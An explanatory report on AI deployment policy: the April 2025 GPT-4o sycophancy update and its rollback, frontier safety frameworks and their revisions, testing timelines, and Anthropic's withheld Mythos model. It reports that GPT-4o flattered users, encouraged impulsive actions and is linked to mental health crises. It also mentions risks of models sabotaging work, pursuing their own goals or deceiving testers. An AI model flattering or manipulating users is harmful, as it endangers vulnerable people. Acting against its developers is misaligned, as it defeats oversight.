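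If such methods improve, the case for learning from the public gets weaker but does not disappear, because the most accurate simulations use recent conversations from an earlier release. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which gave less accurate but still informative predictions. Developers can also learn from internal deployment, which is how OpenAI found the new failures of its long-running model in 2026.

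### When exposure teaches nothing

A developer learns from a fault in public use only if somebody recognises it, and users who enjoy the fault may praise it instead of reporting it. Suppose a fault appears about once in 100,000 conversations, and only one in 100 people who meet it recognises and reports it. In a million conversations, the fault appears about ten times, but the developer has about a 9.5% chance of receiving even one report. It would have the same chance of finding the fault in 10,000 laboratory tests.

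Harm that appears late causes a different problem. If the model has a million conversations a week and the fault does no visible harm for eight weeks, about 80 people will have encountered the fault by the time the first shows signs of harm. The developer can still withdraw the model, but that may not help those people. It also has to connect an injury in June with a conversation in April, and it may have changed the model more than once in between.

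Correcting failures after release may not be enough when the first one could be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues point out that a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Release would eventually reveal it, but only by letting it happen. A developer can learn from a wrong answer about a train timetable and correct the next one, but if the first failure helps somebody start an epidemic, it is too late to prevent the harm. Developers therefore need evidence about such dangers before release, even if their tests are imperfect.

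### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, for example by giving overly agreeable answers, without improving those answers. The updated model also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive actions. Advocates of gradual release argue that it lets developers find and fix everyday faults like these.

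OpenAI explained the cause of the model's flattery in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model writes answers, an automatic system scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

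So the feedback meant to improve the model probably helped cause the fault. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns of a broader version of this problem. When new models learn from the results that users chose to keep, those choices become a hidden training target that may conflict with the model's safety training.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before launch. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update.

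Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spent time talking to each new model in what the company called "vibe checks", thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred answers from the update, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

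OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. This may be compatible with the employees' account, since OpenAI also said it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If the employees are right, people inside the company had already identified the problem when it shipped the update.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users quickly complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

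Judged by those few days, the policy worked. Users noticed the fault, and OpenAI reversed the update, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. But the fault was common enough to find without releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people. The A/B test had already exposed users to it, and OpenAI had read their enthusiasm as a good sign.

The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. In August, OpenAI released its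 next default model, GPT-5, which experts judged safer for people in distress.

The slower harms were harder to see. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. These cases show how long serious problems can continue when a developer is not looking for them, but they do not measure the effect of HH, which was public for only a few days, or show how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

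After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was only a matter of judgement. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and sometimes offer volunteers an early "alpha" version. Outsiders can check the announcements and the alpha versions, but they usually can't see whether a tester's doubts have blocked a launch. OpenAI did not say how strong those doubts would have to be.

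### Whether each release speeds up rivals

Gradual release is meant to allow more time for learning and correction, but every release also shows competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. OpenAI addressed this objection in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that releases would encourage a race, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI said this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

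OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay. OpenAI noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when a new ability is easy to try. ChatGPT, for example, began as a free preview, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit it with setting off a boom that put OpenAI in direct competition with companies such as Google.

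In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI replied that it may be safer for AGI to arrive soon and develop slowly than to arrive later and develop fast. If researchers hold back for years while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up, which OpenAI called a "compute overhang". Somebody could then use it all at once and make a sudden leap. Starting earlier would leave less room for such a leap and more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

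This reply holds only if releases use up spare computing power without creating much more. But successful products bring in money that AI companies can spend on chips. OpenAI said it was selling access to GPT-3 partly to fund its research. A release could therefore shorten the time available without slowing later progress.

OpenAI also said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits. It did not say how it would measure this. Its founding charter commits it to stop competing with and help a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, but that commitment covers only the last stage of a race.

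Competition can also weaken a company's willingness to correct its mistakes. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had already said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

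### Whether users agreed to be test subjects

If a company releases a model partly to discover its faults, the people who use it are taking part in an experiment. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this with medicine, where the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 set rules for research on people. According to the article, generative AI systems are "constantly experimenting on human subjects" without comparable institutional checks.

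The objection is stronger for some releases than for others. Developers in the GPT-3 beta had applied to join and knew that it was a trial. ChatGPT's first users could read that it was a research preview with known faults. But the people who received HH in April 2025 could not have agreed to test it, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI defends gradual release by arguing that people need experience of AI before they can have a say in how it develops. In its April 2023 safety post, it wrote that everyone affected should have "a significant say", and that iterative deployment had brought people into the discussion more effectively than if they had not used the tools. This is plausible, and the public argument about AI did grow after ChatGPT. But giving people a say in the next system doesn't mean they have agreed to the risks of the current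 one. Some of those at risk, such as people who receive spam that a model wrote, are not users.

The volunteer alpha versions that OpenAI promised are a better answer because people choose to take part, but the volunteers may not resemble the public. Someone who signs up to look for faults in a chatbot may be less likely to be swayed by it than someone who comes to it alone and in distress.

### The comparison with drug trials

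Medical developers also release new products in steps and learn from each step. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) describes the process for a vaccine. Experts first review its design, then researchers test it in a controlled laboratory setting, often on animals. Later, they compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and in a further stage they monitor the vaccine in wider use.

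In a drug trial, researchers normally write down beforehand what they will measure and what would count as success. They obtain participants' consent, and an outside regulator decides whether the drug can be sold. OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 and DALL·E without publishing a comparable standard, and made each decision itself.

Drug trials also miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, there is only about a 26% chance that it will appear in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. Regulators therefore expect companies to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale, so the comparison with drug trials is not an argument against learning from use.

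AI companies also can't easily copy the whole drug trial process. A drug stays the same from one phase to the next, while OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in its first year. A trial lasting several years would be out of date long before it ended. A drug also has a stated purpose, which gives researchers something definite to measure, whereas people use the same chatbot to write code, do homework and talk about their marriages.

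Companies could still borrow the practice of setting criteria in advance. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes this for AI in hospitals. A system would move in four phases from component testing to supervised clinical use, and success in one phase would not be enough to start the next. Each move would require acceptance criteria set beforehand, named people responsible, a rollback procedure and a record of remaining risks. After release, agreed warning signs would trigger retraining, suspension or withdrawal.

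A rule like this need not take years to apply. Before running the A/B test on HH, OpenAI could have decided to hold any update its testers found strange until someone had measured what was bothering them. The favourable numbers would then not have been enough to launch HH.

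## 2023 to early 2026: Safety tests and scaling commitments as public promises

From 2023, the leading AI companies began to set criteria in advance for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not for everyday faults like flattery. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

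### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, stated safeguards must be in place before training or release continues. The developer has to define dangerous capabilities and test for them, but it doesn't have to predict when a model will reach them. It also has to wait if the safeguards are not ready, and a policy without this requirement is only a plan for improving safeguards.

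The developer also has to test often enough to catch a model before it passes the threshold. In its first policy, Anthropic promised new tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also intended the tests to give warning early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold increase that triggered new tests, a model should not have been able to pass the real threshold between two rounds of tests.

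Anthropic did not fully keep to this. Reviewing its first year in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had put people at little risk. They were small, and outsiders know of them only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic partly resolved the differences between practice and policy by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely.

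Anthropic hoped the policy would make its staff work faster on safeguards, because a launch could depend on them. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law. If a model crossed a threshold, the company hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It described these hopes in the post announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

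### What the three companies promised

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but promised to define each level before it built models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, seven weeks before it first applied ASL-3 protections, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels.

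OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model again after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if this second rating was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if it was High or lower.

In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and began rating a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. It could now release a High model if it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. A Critical model also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI first gave that rating in 2026. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other policies.

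Google DeepMind's safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The first version covered autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Google called it exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. Later versions added recommended security levels to prevent theft of model weights, then a level for harmful manipulation and an approach to models that might work against their developers.

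| Threshold | Example | Before release | Before further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-3 (2023) | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Expert attackers must fail to show a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | Security must protect the weights from theft |
| OpenAI High (2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Security controls must meet OpenAI's High standard |
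| OpenAI Critical (2025) | The model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat | As for High, to a stricter standard | OpenAI halts development until it has specified suitable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind critical capability level (2025) | The model helps people cause severe harm with biological weapons | A company body must approve a written safety case | Google recommends a level of security for the weights |

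Some of these thresholds are quite precise. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes making progress like that between its o1 and o3 models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which each company interprets for itself.

### "Reached the threshold" and "cannot rule it out"

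Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it was applying the protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model. The protections included classifiers that blocked dangerous questions and answers, and security measures that made the weights harder to steal.

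The two statements differ because the tests are better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. A model that fails a quiz on growing viruses probably can't guide somebody through the work, but one that passes may still be little help in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies in practical skill.

Failing the quiz can be much stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes 99% of the time, but a harmless one now has enough general knowledge to pass 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. If it passes, the company can no longer use the quiz as evidence of safety, but the chance that the model is dangerous rises only to about 12%.

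Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models could by then pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It had supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

Saying "we cannot rule it out" lets a company add safeguards without waiting for a study that might take most of a year. Anthropic's policy also encouraged this wording, because from October 2024 it required the safeguards unless the company could make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The wording has commercial advantages too, since the company appears careful without telling customers, regulators and courts that its product helps people make weapons. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying that it had no definitive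 evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

But "we cannot rule it out" is a poor argument for asking anyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped to rally companies and governments when a model crossed a threshold, but it later conceded that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

Anthropic also had some freedom to decide when doubt about a threshold was enough to trigger its requirements. Its policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would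 like". It voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which gave the public much of what crossing the threshold would have required. In the case of biology, by contrast, difficulty in ruling out a threshold had triggered the full protections.

Eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. It explained that misuse of biology was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but changing a standard a week before having to meet it invites suspicion that the company would otherwise have failed.

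### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's 2023 policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptably low. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause. The promise did not depend on how dangerous other companies' models were, although another clause in the policy allowed exceptions.

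Anthropic removed that language in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version separated the safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt whatever others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. The first group included keeping its ASL-3 protections. The recommendations included security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, and a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm would not become much more likely. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

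Anthropic still promised to delay development and release in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If it was about to build such a model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, it would wait until it could make a strong argument for safety or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong argument for safety, it would wait until it matched them.

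Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

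Anthropic also argued in the announcement that ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for caution, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

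The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find its own models safe. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work, perhaps for years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said he had felt strong pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

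Karnofsky also acknowledged that earlier versions of the policy had made it easy to believe Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He thought such a commitment had never been a good idea and that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. People who had joined or defended the company because of the promise could fairly reply that Anthropic had benefited from that impression for more than two years and corrected it only when it wanted to change course.

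In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In the second part, which examines the new text, he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's intentions because it could change the contents at any time.

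News reports tended to oversimplify the new policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy contains no such rule. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, so it can either stop or continue.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They set out three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund thought the third option was the best, and they had never expected Anthropic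 to pause anyway.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning to the world because it would have required a sacrifice. Reporting an unacceptably high risk while justifying the model's release would not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

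In return, Anthropic mainly offered information. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that posed significant extra risk, and explaining why it thought the benefits justified the dangers. If the case for proceeding depended heavily on risks that rivals were already creating, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, would have to approve the report. An outside reviewer would have to examine a report only if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed significant parts from the public version.

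Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates that it would grade in public but did not treat as hard commitments. Some goals were specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic graded the result itself, using the test it had described in February.

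That is more than most companies have offered. But a bad result, which was supposed to stop a release under version 2.2, leads instead to a published explanation under version 3.0, except in those two situations.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic had left itself an exception from the beginning, and over time the exception grew. OpenAI and Google added clauses of their own.

| Policy | What the company may do |
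|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
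| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Consider how little risk its model adds to that of competitors' models when it decides on a release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Go ahead without the stronger safeguards, except in the two situations where it promised to delay |

Anthropic put its 2024 clause in a footnote and promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. In 2026, Anthropic changed its starting point from strong safeguards that it might lower if other developers were lax to weaker ones that it would raise if others were careful or far behind.

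Under the conditions of its clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement makes OpenAI's use of its clause easier to check than Google's, because Google can apply its clause without telling anyone.

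The argument for these clauses is that a careful company does little good by stopping alone, because one more source of dangerous help adds less risk when others are already available. But each company is also part of the market against which the others judge themselves. Suppose one company releases a model whose safeguards stop 80% of attacks, and a second then lowers its own standard from 95% to 85%. A third company that compares itself with the second now has grounds to lower its standard too. The total risk rises even though each company judges that it has added only a little.

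Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopted at similar cost, which could raise standards. It added that it would not necessarily delay a release to match one.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause when the policy did not require it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that its specific commitments did not cover. This addresses some of the alarm about version 3.0, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has considered a pause.

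In another April revision, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This dealt with one of the weaknesses that Williams and Freund had found, since Anthropic no longer had sole control over when these reviews happened.

The other main changes were to the thresholds. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. From May 2026, it covered models that could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose skill is now the main barrier to such weapons. The new wording is clearer about what Anthropic fears, though a model could help considerably without being able to replace a leading specialist.

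Anthropic found the threshold for automated AI research even harder to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI improved twice as fast. These differ because doubling the work that goes into research need not double the results. In April, Anthropic said it meant the second.

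In July it dealt with a further case. Suppose that AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress slow down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wanted the threshold to mark the point where improvement begins to feed on itself. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". (In November 2026 it determined that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports.)

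A company that is still redefining a threshold as its models approach it has not really set a criterion in advance. Anthropic did explain each change in a public log, and it is sensible to refine a definition as knowledge improves.

### An assessment of 12 frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared the published policies of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. They then scored each company on every criterion from 0 to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups and another the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

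Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. A comparison with AI companies' existing policies is more telling, since a company that copied the best one on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

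Companies scored lowest overall on the group of criteria for risk analysis. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the likelihood and the severity of harm. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what chance of this it would tolerate. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a standard that attempts to get around the safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time.

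Several other gaps were almost as wide:

- Nine companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored 10% at most.
- The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Companies mostly described research that they hoped to do.
- Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for the policy.

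Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored as high as 50% for committing to halt development if safeguards fell short. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic's score refers to version 2.2, so it includes credit for a promise the company has since withdrawn.

Stelling and colleagues also tracked the changes Google and xAI made to their frameworks in 2025. Google changed its statement that safety cases "will be updated" through further testing to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its threshold for how much a model would have to speed up AI research changed from doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also stopped naming the councils that would make the decisions. xAI had published specific thresholds in a draft but left them out of the final version in August 2025. By then it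 had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

Neither company explained these changes. Anthropic explained at length what was arguably a bigger retreat in version 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can be open about such changes.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well without keeping its promises, or score badly because it doesn't publish everything it does. They also depend on what the assessors value. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts other safety work, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

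### Late and missing system cards

A promise to publish is easier to check than a promise to be safe, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report. In July 2023, leading American companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of all significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and others promised to be open about how they carried out their safety frameworks.

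Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it the company's most intelligent model. Within days, anyone could use it for free. Google published the first model card for it on April 16, about three weeks after the release. The company explained that the March version was experimental and that it published cards when a model became generally available.

The card was not late by Google's own definition, but the risk to the public does not depend on whether the developer calls a release "experimental". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied the accusation.

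OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable) and so would not get a separate card. GPT-4.1 was available only through the API at first. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model was no more intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a card.

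GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, which is a fair reason to expect no new catastrophic danger from it. It is a less convincing reason to publish no test results, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at programming, and a model can have new faults without being the most capable. OpenAI had promised to report its test results for "major deployments", and it also decided which deployments were major.

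xAI had less of an excuse. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share the results of its tests.

### How long outside testers had

The 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, are four working weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what companies and testers have disclosed about how long outsiders had to test models before release. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did most of the research and a person checked some of it, so individual entries could be wrong, but most quote a system card or a tester's own report.

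| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
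| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European figure. METR first received a version on July 10, 2025, exactly four weeks before the launch, and worked on it for three weeks. Evaluators did not get more time after the code appeared, and one of the newest models had the shortest time of all. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

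A short test does not necessarily violate the code. Under the code, 20 days is appropriate for most risks but not all, and the code came after the first four models in the table. Companies also test their own models for longer. Many other outside tests had no published duration, and some of those may have been longer.

Short testing periods can still limit what testers find. In a few days they can run existing tests, but they can't easily investigate odd results or design new experiments. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card.

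## April to June 2026: Anthropic announces a model it withholds

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

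Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

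Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some people would use them without any commitment to safety. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before that happened.

Anthropic named itself and 11 other organisations as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. On its programme page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic called this a "gated research preview".

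Some of the launch claims were easy to check later. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document's contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had those details in April. Anthropic also promised to report its results within 90 days, and published a first report after 45.

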